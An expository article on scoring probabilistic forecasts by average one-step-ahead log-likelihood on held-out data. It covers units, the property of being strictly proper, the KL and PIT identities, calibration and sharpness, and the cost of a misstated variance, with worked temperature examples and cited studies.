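# Scoring probabilistic forecasts by average one-step-ahead log-likelihood on held-out data

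## The score, its names and its units

The mean log score measures how well a forecaster's stated probabilities matched what later happened. It applies to probabilistic forecasts, which give a distribution of possible outcomes rather than the single best guess of a point forecast. For each forecast, the scorer takes the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster had assigned to the value that occurred. The mean log score is the average of these logarithms over many forecasts, and a higher average is better. Econometricians use it to compare models of financial returns, and Bayesian statisticians use it to choose among models of all kinds. The forecasting site Metaculus also evaluates its participants with a logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

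For a continuous quantity such as temperature, each exact value has probability zero, so the forecast is a probability density. The probability that the outcome falls in a short interval is roughly the density there times the interval's length.

Suppose observations $y_1, \dots, y_T$ arrive in order. The predictive density $p_t$ is the density that a forecaster assigns to the possible values of $y_t$ before seeing it. In a one-step-ahead forecast the forecaster builds $p_t$ from information up to observation $t-1$ and nothing later. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, a study of how to combine forecasts of stock returns, do not mind where the density comes from. It may come from a model with estimated parameters or, in the extreme, from judgment alone, so long as it respects that cut-off in time and is mathematically complete. The holdout is the stretch of data on which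 the forecasts face scoring, and which the forecaster did not use to choose or first fit the model. If the first $t_0$ observations serve for fitting, the mean log score is

$$\bar S = \frac{1}{T-t_0}\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T} \ln p_t(y_t).$$

Each holdout observation first determines the score of $p_t$ and then becomes part of the information the forecaster uses to build $p_{t+1}$.

By the chain rule of probability, the product of the one-step-ahead densities is the joint density of the whole holdout given the earlier data, so the summed log scores in the formula are the logarithm of that joint density. Gustafsson and Villani (2026) start from this identity in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*. The log marginal likelihood of a Bayesian model, its log density for the entire data set, is a sum of $T$ one-step-ahead terms. Dropping the first $t_0$ terms removes those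 that the prior (the distribution assumed for the parameters before any data) influences most.

An ordinary in-sample log-likelihood makes a model look better than a held-out score does, because the model was estimated on the same data used to evaluate it. Geweke and Amisano point out that when a forecaster re-estimates a model at every date, the summed log score is lower than the maximized full-sample log-likelihood.

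### Three days by hand

Take three days of temperature forecasts in degrees Celsius. Each morning two forecasters state a Gaussian (bell-shaped) density for the day's maximum. They always agree on its centre $\mu$ and disagree about its standard deviation $\sigma$: 1 degree for the narrow forecast, 2 degrees for the wide one. The log of a Gaussian density at the outcome $y$ is

$$\ln p(y) = -\tfrac12\ln(2\pi) - \ln\sigma - \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

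where the first term is always −0.919. On the first day both forecasters expected 14 degrees and the thermometer reached 14.5. The narrow forecast scores −0.919 − 0 − 0.125 = −1.044. The wide one scores −0.919 − 0.693 − 0.031 = −1.643.

| Day | Centre | Outcome | Error | Narrow (σ = 1) | Wide (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14.5 | 0.5 | −1.044 | −1.643 |
| 2 | 15 | 14.0 | −1.0 | −1.419 | −1.737 |
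| 3 | 13 | 15.5 | 2.5 | −4.044 | −2.393 |
| Mean | | | | −2.169 | −1.925 |

The narrow forecast scores higher on two of the three days but has the lower average, because its shortfall on the third day is larger than its combined lead on the other two. Both forecasters' point forecasts have a root mean squared error of 1.58 degrees, so that measure does not distinguish them.

### Names and signs

The same quantity goes by many names, and the names do not show whether it was summed or averaged, whether higher or lower is better, or what information each forecast used. For example, *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) defines its score for independent observations and bases every prediction on one fixed training set, whereas in one-step-ahead scoring the history behind each forecast grows.

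| Name | What it usually denotes | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Log predictive density score (LPDS) | Sum over the holdout, as in Gustafsson and Villani | Higher |
| Log predictive score | Sum over all scored dates, as in Geweke and Amisano | Higher |
| Test log-likelihood, predictive log-likelihood, test log-predictive | Average over held-out data, as in Deshpande and colleagues | Higher |
| Prequential log score ("predictive sequential") | Sum or average of one-step-ahead log densities | Higher |
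| Negative log predictive density (NLPD) | Test log-likelihood with its sign reversed | Lower |
| Ignorance score (meteorology) | Minus the log density of a forecast | Lower |

The abbreviation LPDS can refer to a sum of log predictive densities over many dates or to a single log density. The LPDS function in the R package shrinkTVP takes one row of test data and returns one log density (Knaus, *Calculate the Log Predictive Density Score for a fitted TVP model*).

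Papers differ on the sign of the score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, have the forecaster maximise it. Waghmare and Ziegel report that most of the more recent literature minimises it, and they concede that a score to be minimised should really be called a loss. A single table can use both conventions. In *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026), one neural network's row lists a density-estimation loss of −0.318, where lower is better, and a log score of −1.534, where higher is better.

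Natural logarithms give scores in nats, and base 2 logarithms give scores in bits. One bit is 0.693 nat. *Likelihood-based Parameter Estimation and Comparison of Dynamical Cognitive Models* (2016), which scores models of where people look in a picture, uses bits and divides by the number of fixations so that long and short sequences of eye movements can be compared. To convert a published figure to a mean log score in nats, a reader may have to divide by the number of scored observations, flip the sign, and multiply by 0.693.

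### Units, and why only differences count

For discrete outcomes, the log score is the log of a probability, so it never rises above zero, and zero means that the forecaster gave the outcome probability one. For a continuous quantity, the score is the log of a density, which can exceed 1 because only the area under the density curve must equal 1. For example, a forecast spread evenly over an interval of length 0.1 has density 10 throughout, so its log score is ln 10 ≈ 2.303 whenever the outcome falls inside the interval. The log score for a continuous quantity can therefore be positive, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

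The score has no upper limit either, because each tenfold narrowing of a Gaussian centred exactly on the outcome adds 2.303 nats. Deshpande and colleagues cite two 2005 papers showing that forecasters can exploit this when rounded data are scored with continuous densities. They can raise the score without limit by concentrating probability in ever narrower intervals around the possible values.

Changing the unit of measurement changes the density and therefore the score. Converting the example from Celsius to Fahrenheit makes each forecast distribution 1.8 times as wide, which divides each density by 1.8 and lowers each log score by ln 1.8 = 0.588. The narrow forecast then averages −2.757 and the wide one −2.512. In units of ten degrees Celsius, the averages would be +0.134 and +0.378. The gap between the two forecasts is 0.244 in each unit.

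More generally, if $z = g(y)$ is a smooth one-to-one transformation of the data, then $\ln p_Z(z) = \ln p_Y(y) - \ln|g'(y)|$. The last term depends only on the outcome, so it changes every forecaster's score by the same amount. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general principle that adding any function of the outcome to a score gives an equivalent score. The scores of a model of log prices and a model of prices are comparable only after one of them is corrected by this term.

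Changing the units can shift the score by much more than the differences between models. Geweke and Amisano scored forecasts of daily S&P 500 returns, measured in percent, on 7,324 trading days. If they had written the returns as fractions, each day's log-likelihood would have risen by ln 100 = 4.605 nats and every model's total by about 33,700, with no change in any comparison.

For the same reason, scores on different series can't be compared, even in the same units. A perfect forecaster of temperatures that scatter with a standard deviation of 3 degrees would average about −2.52, worse than either forecaster in the table, because those temperatures are harder to predict.

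What does carry meaning is the difference between two forecasters on the same observations. If $p_t$ and $r_t$ are their densities and $n$ is the number of observations, then

$$\exp(\bar S_p - \bar S_r) = \left(\prod_t \frac{p_t(y_t)}{r_t(y_t)}\right)^{1/n},$$

which is the geometric mean of the density ratios. In the example the daily ratios of wide to narrow are 0.549, 0.728 and 5.210. Their product is 2.08 and its cube root is 1.277, which equals $e^{0.244}$. The wide forecast gave the outcomes about 28% more density per day, in this geometric sense. Small gaps compound: a mean advantage of 0.01 nat is a 1% higher density per observation, but over 1,000 observations the joint density is larger by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

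The score can also be read in terms of data compression. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that an ideal code uses minus the base-2 logarithm of an outcome's probability, in bits, to describe that outcome. A gain of 0.244 nat therefore shortens the description by 0.35 bit per day.

The second is about betting. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and plays games that the forecaster regards as fair. The gambler can bet so that each day's capital is the previous day's times the ratio of the gambler's density to the forecaster's. A gambler who held the wide forecast and bet against the narrow one would have gone from £1 to £0.55, then to £0.40, and finally to £2.08. Dawid and Vovk argue that the forecaster should be discredited if such capital grows without limit.

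### Proper scores

A score is useful for judging forecasts only if it gives the forecaster no incentive to misreport. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if stating the distribution an outcome comes from maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other distribution does equally well. Squared error of the stated mean is proper, because no forecast beats the true mean on average, but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean gets the same score.

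The log score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one inequality: $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Let $q$ be the true density and $p$ the stated one, and assume that the expected score of $q$ is finite. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(Y)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(Y)] = \int q \ln\frac{p}{q} \;\le\; \int q\left(\frac{p}{q} - 1\right) = \int_{q>0} p \;-\; 1 \;\le\; 0,$$

where the integrals run over the values with $q > 0$. Equality requires $p = q$ there, which leaves $p$ no probability to place anywhere else. The size of the shortfall is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the subject of the next section.

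Without the logarithm, the score would reward overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster believes the outcome follows a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. If the score were the raw density at the outcome, the forecaster would expect 0.282 for reporting that belief and 0.397 for claiming a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the log score, the expected scores are −1.42 for the honest report and −48.6 for the false one. R-universe's *Prediction scores*, a software tutorial, lists the raw density among the improper scores.

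Under a strictly proper scoring rule, if two forecasters each make the best use of their information, and the second has all the information the first has and more, the second can expect the better score. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) lists this result among the advantages of such rules.

### Local scores

Many scores are strictly proper, but the logarithmic score is also local, meaning that it depends on the forecast only through the density at the value that occurred. Geweke and Amisano credit de Finetti and Savage (1963) and Shuford and colleagues (1966) with showing that the logarithm is the only proper local score for three or more discrete outcomes, up to a positive multiple and an added function of the outcome. Bernardo extended the result to continuous outcomes in 1979.

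With three or more possible outcomes, a proper score that is local, meaning it depends only on the outcome and the probability stated for it, must be logarithmic if it varies smoothly with that probability. Write the score as $s(y, z)$, where $z$ is the probability stated for the outcome $y$. A forecaster who states the true probabilities must not be able to raise the expected score by shifting a little probability from outcome $a$ to outcome $b$, so $z \cdot \partial s/\partial z$ must have the same value for both outcomes at their true probabilities $q_a$ and $q_b$. With a third outcome, $q_b$ can vary while $q_a$ stays fixed, so this value must be a constant $c$. Integrating $\partial s/\partial z = c/z$ gives $s = c \ln z + g(y)$. The argument fails with only two outcomes because one probability fixes the other. Every score is then local, including other proper scores such as the squared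 difference between the stated probability and the 0-or-1 outcome.

"Essentially the only" needs another caveat for continuous outcomes. If a score may also depend on the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome, others qualify, among them the Hyvärinen score, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as useful for models whose densities cannot be normalised.

Because the score is local, it gives no credit for probability placed near the outcome. On the third day of the example the temperature reached 15.5, and the narrow forecast, centred on 13, had a density of 0.0175 there. A very vague forecast, centred on 2.7 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, has the same density at 15.5, so both score −4.04, even though the narrow forecast put 69% of its probability within 3 degrees of the outcome and the vague one only 11%. Scores that take account of distance, such as the CRPS, distinguish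 between the two forecasts. Whether they should depends on what the forecast is for. An investigator who wants to know which model made the data more probable does not need to credit near misses, while someone who pays in proportion to the size of the error may well want to.

### Origins

I. J. Good proposed rewarding forecasts with a logarithmic score in a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, published the next year. He wanted to encourage accurate probability estimates, and he noted the connection with information theory. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (Bernardo, 1979) considers the design of experiments, where a scientist can rarely say what a result would be worth. It shows that choosing the experiment with the greatest expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, given a reasonable constraint on the utility function.

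The sequential side of the score comes from A. Philip Dawid, whose *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) set out the "prequential" approach. It turns any method of inference into a forecasting system and judges it by its one-step-ahead forecasts. Because no observation helps to forecast itself, as Dawid later put it in *Prequential Analysis*, the procedure avoids the optimism of testing a model on its own training data. Under the weak prequential principle, as Dawid and Vovk state it, an evaluation of a forecaster may depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed. This rules out, for example, checking outcomes against the probabilities a forecaster's model gave them before any data came in, because two models can issue identical forecasts at every step of the observed sequence and still disagree about those earlier probabilities. The mean log score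 satisfies the principle because it uses only the probability or density that each issued forecast gave to the outcome.

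## What the score rewards on average

Suppose an outcome comes from a density $q$ and the forecaster states $p$. Adding and subtracting $\ln q$ inside the expected log score splits it into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(Y)] = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(Y)] - \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln\frac{q(Y)}{p(Y)}\right] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

$H(q)$ is the Shannon entropy of the true distribution, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected score lost by forecasting $p$ instead of $q$, which appeared in the proof that the log score is strictly proper.

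For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the entropy is $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e) + \ln\sigma$, or $1.419 + \ln\sigma$. If $\sigma = 2$, a forecaster who knows the true distribution expects a score of −2.112. A forecaster who has the right spread but misses the true mean by half a standard deviation expects 0.125 nat less. In general, an error of $\delta$ in the centre lowers the expected score by $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The next section derives the formula for a misstated variance.

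For a given set of information, the entropy term does not depend on $p$. More information changes the term by replacing $q$ with a different conditional distribution. That distribution has lower entropy on average, though a particular piece of news, such as a storm warning, can raise the entropy.

Over a holdout of $n$ observations the true density differs from one date to the next. Write $g_t$ for the density of $y_t$ given everything available at $t-1$. Then

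$$\mathbb{E}[\bar S] = -\frac1n\sum_t \mathbb{E}[H(g_t)] - \frac1n\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(g_t\,\|\,p_t)].$$

With real data, we don't know $g_t$ even after seeing the outcomes, so we can't tell how much of a poor mean log score comes from a series that is hard to predict and how much from a poor forecaster. Comparing two forecasters on the same observations avoids this problem because the entropy terms cancel, and the expected gap between their scores is the difference between their divergences from $g_t$.

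### The probability integral transform

A different calculation on the same forecasts shows what kind of mistake a forecaster makes. The probability integral transform (PIT) of an observation is

$$u_t = P_t(y_t),$$

where $P_t$ is the cumulative distribution function of the forecast. It is the probability that the forecaster gave to a value no larger than the one observed. On the three days of temperature forecasts, the PITs of the narrow forecast were 0.69, 0.16 and 0.994, and those of the wide one were 0.60, 0.31 and 0.89.

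If the forecasts are right, each tenth of the forecast distribution contains the outcome a tenth of the time. The PITs are then uniform between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. Mitchell and Hall (2005) point out in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC* that the PITs of one-step-ahead forecasts should also be independent of one another.

Departures from flatness have recognisable shapes:

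- Forecasts that are too wide give a hump, because outcomes collect in the middle of the stated distributions.
- Forecasts that are too narrow give a U. If the stated standard deviation is half the true one, 41% of outcomes have a PIT below 0.05 or above 0.95, where 10% should.
- Biased forecasts give a slope. If the forecasts sit too high, outcomes fall too often in the lower part and the histogram slopes down.

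These readings can be wrong. Forecasts that are too high half the time and too low the other half also produce a U, even if every stated variance is correct.

### What recalibration can gain

The PIT and the log score are more closely related than they look. The PIT is a smooth one-to-one transformation of the outcome, so, like a change of units, it leaves the gap between two log densities alone. On the PIT scale the forecaster's own density becomes uniform, and its logarithm is zero. The true density becomes

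$$\pi_t(u) = \frac{g_t(y)}{p_t(y)}, \qquad y = P_t^{-1}(u),$$

which is the density of the PIT itself. So $\ln g_t(y_t) - \ln p_t(y_t) = \ln \pi_t(u_t)$, and taking expectations given the information available at $t-1$ yields

$$\mathrm{KL}(g_t\,\|\,p_t) = \mathbb{E}_{t-1}[\ln \pi_t(u_t)] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\text{uniform}).$$

The expected shortfall in log score equals the divergence of the probability integral transform (PIT) distribution from uniform. Wu and Griffin (2026) state this identity in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* and trace it to Berkowitz (2001). Mitchell and Hall used it to judge published forecasts of UK inflation without estimating the true density.

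A biased forecast illustrates the identity. Suppose the true distribution is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the forecast is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and the same variance. The density of the PIT then falls steeply, from about 2.0 at $u = 0.05$ to 0.39 at $u = 0.95$. Its divergence from uniform is 0.125 nats, which equals the expected log-likelihood lost by placing the forecast mean half a standard deviation too high.

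The identity also limits what anyone can gain by repairing forecasts after the fact. Recalibration passes the forecaster's distribution function through an increasing map $\tau_t$ from the unit interval onto itself, so that the new distribution function is $\tau_t(P_t(y))$. By the chain rule the log score changes by $\ln \tau_t'(u_t)$, and Wu and Griffin show that the expected change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t-1}[\ln\tau_t'(u_t)] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\text{uniform}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\tau_t').$$

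Recalibration can improve the score by at most the divergence of the PIT distribution from uniform, and only a map whose slope $\tau_t'$ matches the PIT density $\pi_t$ achieves this maximum. A map whose slope matches $\pi_t$ badly makes the score worse.

Wu and Griffin's applications fit this account. They recalibrated forecasts of monthly returns for nine currencies against the dollar. When the forecasts were already close to calibrated, no method raised the log score significantly, and one flexible map lowered it by about 0.04 nat a month for two currencies. A second set of forecasts, which combined the same models differently, had intervals that were too wide. Recalibrating these added up to 0.05 nat a month, with significant gains for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen. The original forecasts of US inflation failed three of four uniformity tests, but the best map, which had two parameters,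 raised the score by only 0.032 nat a quarter, and a map with 13 parameters lowered it by 0.045. Neither change was statistically significant, so the inflation results are weak evidence about which map to prefer. They do show that estimating a map can lower the score by more than the small amount there is to gain.

### The identity is conditional on past information

A forecaster can have a flat PIT histogram and still lose log-likelihood, because the $\pi_t$ in the identity is the density of the PIT given what was known before observation $t$, whereas the histogram pools the PITs of all dates.

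In this example, only one of two forecasters has information. On each date a number $m$ comes from $N(0,1)$, where the second entry is the variance, and then the outcome comes from $N(m,1)$. The informed forecaster sees $m$ and states $N(m,1)$. The uninformed forecaster states $N(0,2)$, which is the correct distribution for someone who does not know $m$. Both have uniform PITs over the whole sample, the uninformed forecaster because the outcomes pooled across dates follow $N(0,2)$.

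Both forecasters are correct given what they know, so each expects minus the entropy of the stated distribution:

$$-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e) = -1.419 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\tfrac12\ln(4\pi e) = -1.766.$$

The gap is $\tfrac12\ln 2 = 0.347$ nat, so the informed forecaster assigns the outcomes about 41% more density per observation, a difference that does not appear in any PIT histogram.

Conditioning on $m$ recovers the gap. Given $m$, the divergence of $N(0,2)$ from the truth is $\tfrac12\ln 2 - \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 m^2$. This is only 0.097 nat when $m = 0$, but it is 1.097 nats when $m = 2$, and 57% of the uninformed forecaster's PITs then lie above 0.9. Since $m^2$ averages 1, the divergence averages $\tfrac12\ln 2$. The uninformed forecaster has this shortfall only if $m$ counts as available information. Otherwise, the true conditional distribution is $N(0,2)$ itself and the divergence is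 zero.

The pooled histogram's divergence from uniform is the most that a single map, the same on every date, could add to the average score. The average of the date-by-date divergences is at least as large, and the difference is the further gain possible from a map that changes with circumstances.

Wu and Griffin simulated a case where the difference is large. A mixture of twenty forecasters' densities was too narrow in some periods and too wide in others. These distortions largely cancelled, so the pooled PIT histogram was nearly flat, although a formal test still rejected uniformity in all ten simulated runs. Maps re-estimated on all past data gained 0.025 or 0.040 nat per observation, depending on the type of map. Maps that adapted to recent PITs or to the forecast's current shape gained between 0.11 and 0.14.

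### Calibration and sharpness

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated the same pair of forecasters on 10,000 dates and added two more. They call the informed forecaster ideal and the uninformed one climatological, after weather forecasters who quote only long-run frequencies. The third, the unfocused forecaster, sees $m$ but states an equal mixture of $N(m,1)$ and $N(m+\tau,1)$, where $\tau$ is 1 or −1 at random. The fourth is named after Hamill, who published a similar example in 2001. It assigns each forecast at random to one of three students, who state $N(m+0.5,\,1)$, $N(m-0.5,\,1)$ and $N(m,\,1.69)$ respectively.

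| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 50% interval | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the 90% interval | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | −1.41 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | −1.75 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | −1.53 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | −1.52 |

The paper reports the scores as penalties, so the table reverses their sign. All four PIT histograms are essentially flat and all four sets of intervals cover about as many outcomes as they should, but the scores differ by up to 0.34 nat.

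In the case of Hamill's forecaster, the two biased students together produce a U-shaped histogram and the student with the wide forecast produces a hump. These nearly cancel, leaving the combined distribution function within 0.0032 of uniform at every point. The students' losses in log score cannot cancel, because each loss is a divergence and a divergence is never negative. The biased students each lose 0.125 nat and the wide one loses 0.058, for an average of 0.103. The expected score is therefore −1.522, as in the simulation.

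Gneiting and colleagues draw from this example the principle that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration is the statistical agreement between the stated distributions and the outcomes. Sharpness is how concentrated the stated distributions are, regardless of the outcomes.

Ranking forecasters by sharpness can mislead when calibration is judged only by whether the pooled PITs are uniform. In one version of an example from Machete (2012), *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*, the outcome is always uniform between 0 and 1. A forecaster puts half the probability on the lowest third of the range on odd dates and half on the highest third on even dates. The pooled PITs are uniform, and each forecast is sharper than the true distribution, with an entropy of −0.059 against 0. Choosing the sharpest forecaster among those with flat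 PIT histograms would therefore favor this one over a forecaster who states the true distribution. The log score favors the true distribution, which scores 0, while this forecaster averages −0.057.

The principle works when forecasts are auto-calibrated, meaning that whenever a forecaster states a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. According to *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026), this is the same as the forecast being ideal relative to the information in the forecast itself. The ideal and climatological forecasters are both auto-calibrated. The unfocused forecaster is not, even though its PITs are uniform, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) uses it to show that a uniform PIT is a weaker property than auto-calibration.

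*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) credits Tsyplakov with proving the sharpness principle in 2011 for auto-calibrated forecasts. For the log score, if outcomes follow each stated $p_t$, the expected score given $p_t$ is $-H(p_t)$, so the mean log score is on average minus the mean entropy of the forecaster's distributions. Ranking auto-calibrated forecasters by log score is therefore the same as ranking them by sharpness, if sharpness is measured by entropy.

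Comparing the mean log score with the average of $-H(p_t)$ tests auto-calibration without requiring the true distribution. A clear difference means that the forecasts are not auto-calibrated, but a small difference does not show that they are. The distributions issued by Hamill's forecaster imply a mean score of −1.506, and the actual mean is −1.522. The two are close because the wide student scores better than its distribution implies, which nearly offsets the worse-than-implied scores of the two biased students.

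Mitchell and Wallis object in *Evaluating Density Forecasts* that the 2007 example is unrealistic for time series and so a poor basis for calling existing calibration checks inadequate. One unrealistic feature is that the simulation draws $m$ afresh on each date, which makes the uninformed forecaster's PITs independent as well as uniform. If $m$ persisted with a correlation of 0.9 from one date to the next, successive outcomes would have a correlation of 0.45, and a test of independence would soon reject the PITs of a forecaster who kept stating $N(0,2)$. That forecaster would also be ignoring past outcomes, which are available to anyone. The objection weakens the claim that calibration checks miss bad forecasters in practice, but the checks still cannot detect that a forecaster lacks information that leaves no trace in past data.

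Gneiting and colleagues also compared methods on real data, forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the Oregon-Washington border. A naive method that started from the latest observed speed had a PIT histogram that looked uniform, while the histogram for a standard autoregressive model had a hump. The autoregressive model nevertheless had the better average CRPS, a proper score that compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome. Its 90% intervals were also narrower, averaging 6.55 metres per second against 7.51 for the naive method.

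### Two faults, one number

The log score measures calibration and sharpness together because miscalibration and missing information both cost nats. Pohle writes the expected score of any forecast as three terms, which for the log score are

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln p_t(Y_t)] = -H(Y) + \text{resolution} - \text{miscalibration}.$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the outcome for someone with no information about the particular date. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) calls it the uncertainty term and derives a decomposition of this kind for strictly proper scores in general. Resolution is how much the information in the forecast would improve the expected score if the forecaster used it perfectly, and miscalibration is how much the forecaster loses by using it badly.

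Pohle extends the example with a forecaster who sees $m$ only through noise and treats the noisy reading $\tilde m$ as exact, stating $N(\tilde m, 1)$. Another sees $m$ perfectly but reverses its sign. Suppose the noise has variance 0.693. The expected scores, starting from $-H(Y) = -1.766$, are then:

| Forecaster | Stated distribution | Resolution | Miscalibration | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
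| Uninformed | $N(0, 2)$ | 0 | 0 | −1.766 |
| Informed | $N(m, 1)$ | 0.347 | 0 | −1.419 |
| Noisy | $N(\tilde m, 1)$ | 0.175 | 0.175 | −1.766 |
| Noisy, recalibrated | $N(0.59\,\tilde m,\ 1.41)$ | 0.175 | 0 | −1.591 |
| Sign reversed | $N(-m, 1)$ | 0.347 | 2.000 | −3.419 |

The uninformed and the noisy forecaster have the same expected score, so the score alone can't show that they need different remedies. The uninformed forecaster can improve only by getting new information, whereas the noisy one already has useful information but overstates its precision. Shrinking the centre of the noisy forecast towards zero and widening its distribution gains 0.175 nat without new data. With any more noise, the noisy forecaster would score below the uninformed one unless its forecasts were recalibrated in this way.

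*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) points out that scores alone cannot identify specific faults such as a systematic bias. Estimating the terms separately would help, but Pohle warns that this is difficult for whole distributions, because it requires estimating how outcomes behave after every kind of distribution a forecaster might state. In practice, forecasters check the PIT histogram and the interval widths alongside the score. These checks are useful for the sign-reversed forecaster, which scores 1.65 nats worse than the uninformed forecaster but would be the best in the table if one sign were changed.

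## How point error and stated variance combine

The Gaussian log score used for the temperature forecasts depends on two numbers, the squared error of the point forecast and the stated variance. With $e = y - \mu$ for the error and $v$ for the stated variance, it is

$$\ln p(y) = -\tfrac12\ln(2\pi) - \tfrac12\ln v - \frac{e^2}{2v}.$$

The term in $\ln v$ is a penalty that grows with the stated variance, whatever the outcome. The last term is a penalty equal to half the squared error divided by the stated variance, so the same error lowers the score less if the forecaster stated a larger variance. Doubling $v$ adds 0.347 nat to the variance penalty and halves the error penalty, so it raises the score only when the outcome is more than 1.18 of the original stated standard deviations from the centre.

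For a single outcome, the best variance in hindsight is the squared error itself. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026), a paper on neural networks that predict a variance along with each mean, differentiates the sum of the two charges with respect to $v$ and gets $(v - e^2)/(2v^2)$, which is zero at $v = e^2$. A forecaster has to state $v$ before seeing $e$, so the relevant quantity is the expected squared error, $M = \mathbb{E}[e^2]$. The expected score is

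$$-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi) - \tfrac12\ln v - \frac{M}{2v},$$

and it peaks at $v = M$.

If the outcome has variance $\sigma^2$ and the centre of the forecast is off by $b$, then $M = \sigma^2 + b^2$, so the best stated variance includes the squared bias. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and $b = 2$. A forecaster who states the true variance of 1 expects to score 2 nats below the true distribution. Stating a variance of 5 reduces the shortfall to 0.80 nats. For the bias of half a standard deviation in the previous section, widening the variance reduces the shortfall only from 0.125 nats to 0.112.

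Errors in estimated parameters enter $M$ in the same way. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) separates the noise in the observations from the error in the fitted function, and points out that a test on held-out observations measures only the two combined. A method that overstates the noise and understates the error in its fitted function can therefore score as well as one that gets both right.

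With $v = M$, the expected score becomes

$$-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e) - \tfrac12\ln M = -1.419 - \ln(\mathrm{RMSE}).$$

When the stated variance matches the mean squared error, the average log-likelihood depends on the RMSE only through its logarithm, so a given percentage cut in RMSE adds the same amount at any scale. A 10% cut adds $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ nat whether the RMSE falls from 2 degrees to 1.8 or from 200 dollars to 180. Of this, 0.095 nat comes from the smaller errors and 0.010 from narrowing the stated variance to match them. If the stated variance was wrong to begin with and doesn't change, the same cut adds 0.024 nat when the variance was four times too large and 0.38 nat when it was four times too small.

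### The cost of a wrong variance

The variance ratio is $r = v/M$, the stated variance divided by the true expected squared error. Subtracting the expected score at $v$ from the expected score at $M$ gives the cost of a wrong ratio:

$$\tfrac12\ln v + \frac{M}{2v} - \tfrac12\ln M - \tfrac12 \;=\; \tfrac12\left(\ln r + \frac1r - 1\right).$$

| Variance ratio $r$ | Cost in nats | Increase in RMSE that costs the same |
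|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.807 | 124% |
| ½ | 0.153 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.013 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.097 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.318 | 37% |

In the three days of temperature forecasts, the squared errors were 0.25, 1 and 6.25, averaging 2.5. The best constant variance in hindsight was therefore 2.5, which would have given an average log-likelihood of −1.877. The narrow forecast stated a variance of 1, which is 0.4 times the best value, so the formula gives a penalty of 0.292 and the average of −2.169 found earlier. The wide forecast stated a variance of 4, which is 1.6 times the best value, so its penalty is only 0.048 and its average is −1.925.

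Small errors in the stated variance $v$ reduce the expected score only slightly. The loss is about 0.01 nat when $v$ is 25% too high and about 0.02 nat when it is 25% too low. For larger errors, understating the variance loses noticeably more than overstating it by the same factor, because the variance term changes with the logarithm of $v$ while the error term changes with $1/v$. The error term can fall only to zero, but it can grow without limit as $v$ shrinks. Stating a quarter of the right variance lowers the variance term by 0.693 nat but raises the expected error term from 0.5 to 2, a net loss of 0.807 nat. Stating four times the right variance raises the variance term by 0.693 nat and lowers the expected error term by 0.375, a net loss of 0.318 nat.

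Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that this asymmetry also holds for several other families of distributions, including the Laplace and the exponential. But the log score penalizes too large a scale more heavily in the inverse gamma family, and it penalizes overestimates and underestimates of scale equally in the Cauchy family. The CRPS has the opposite asymmetry, so a forecast with half the right variance gets a better score than one with double.

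Buchweitz and colleagues compared how the log score and the CRPS ranked ten leading forecasters of weekly Covid-19 deaths in US states. On average, the four forecasters with the widest distributions ranked two places higher under the log score than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower. They also corrected the mean of 30 climate models' forecasts of summer temperature extremes, then replaced each forecast that was too narrow at a given place with one too wide by the same factor. This lowered the average divergence that corresponds to the log score for all 30 models.

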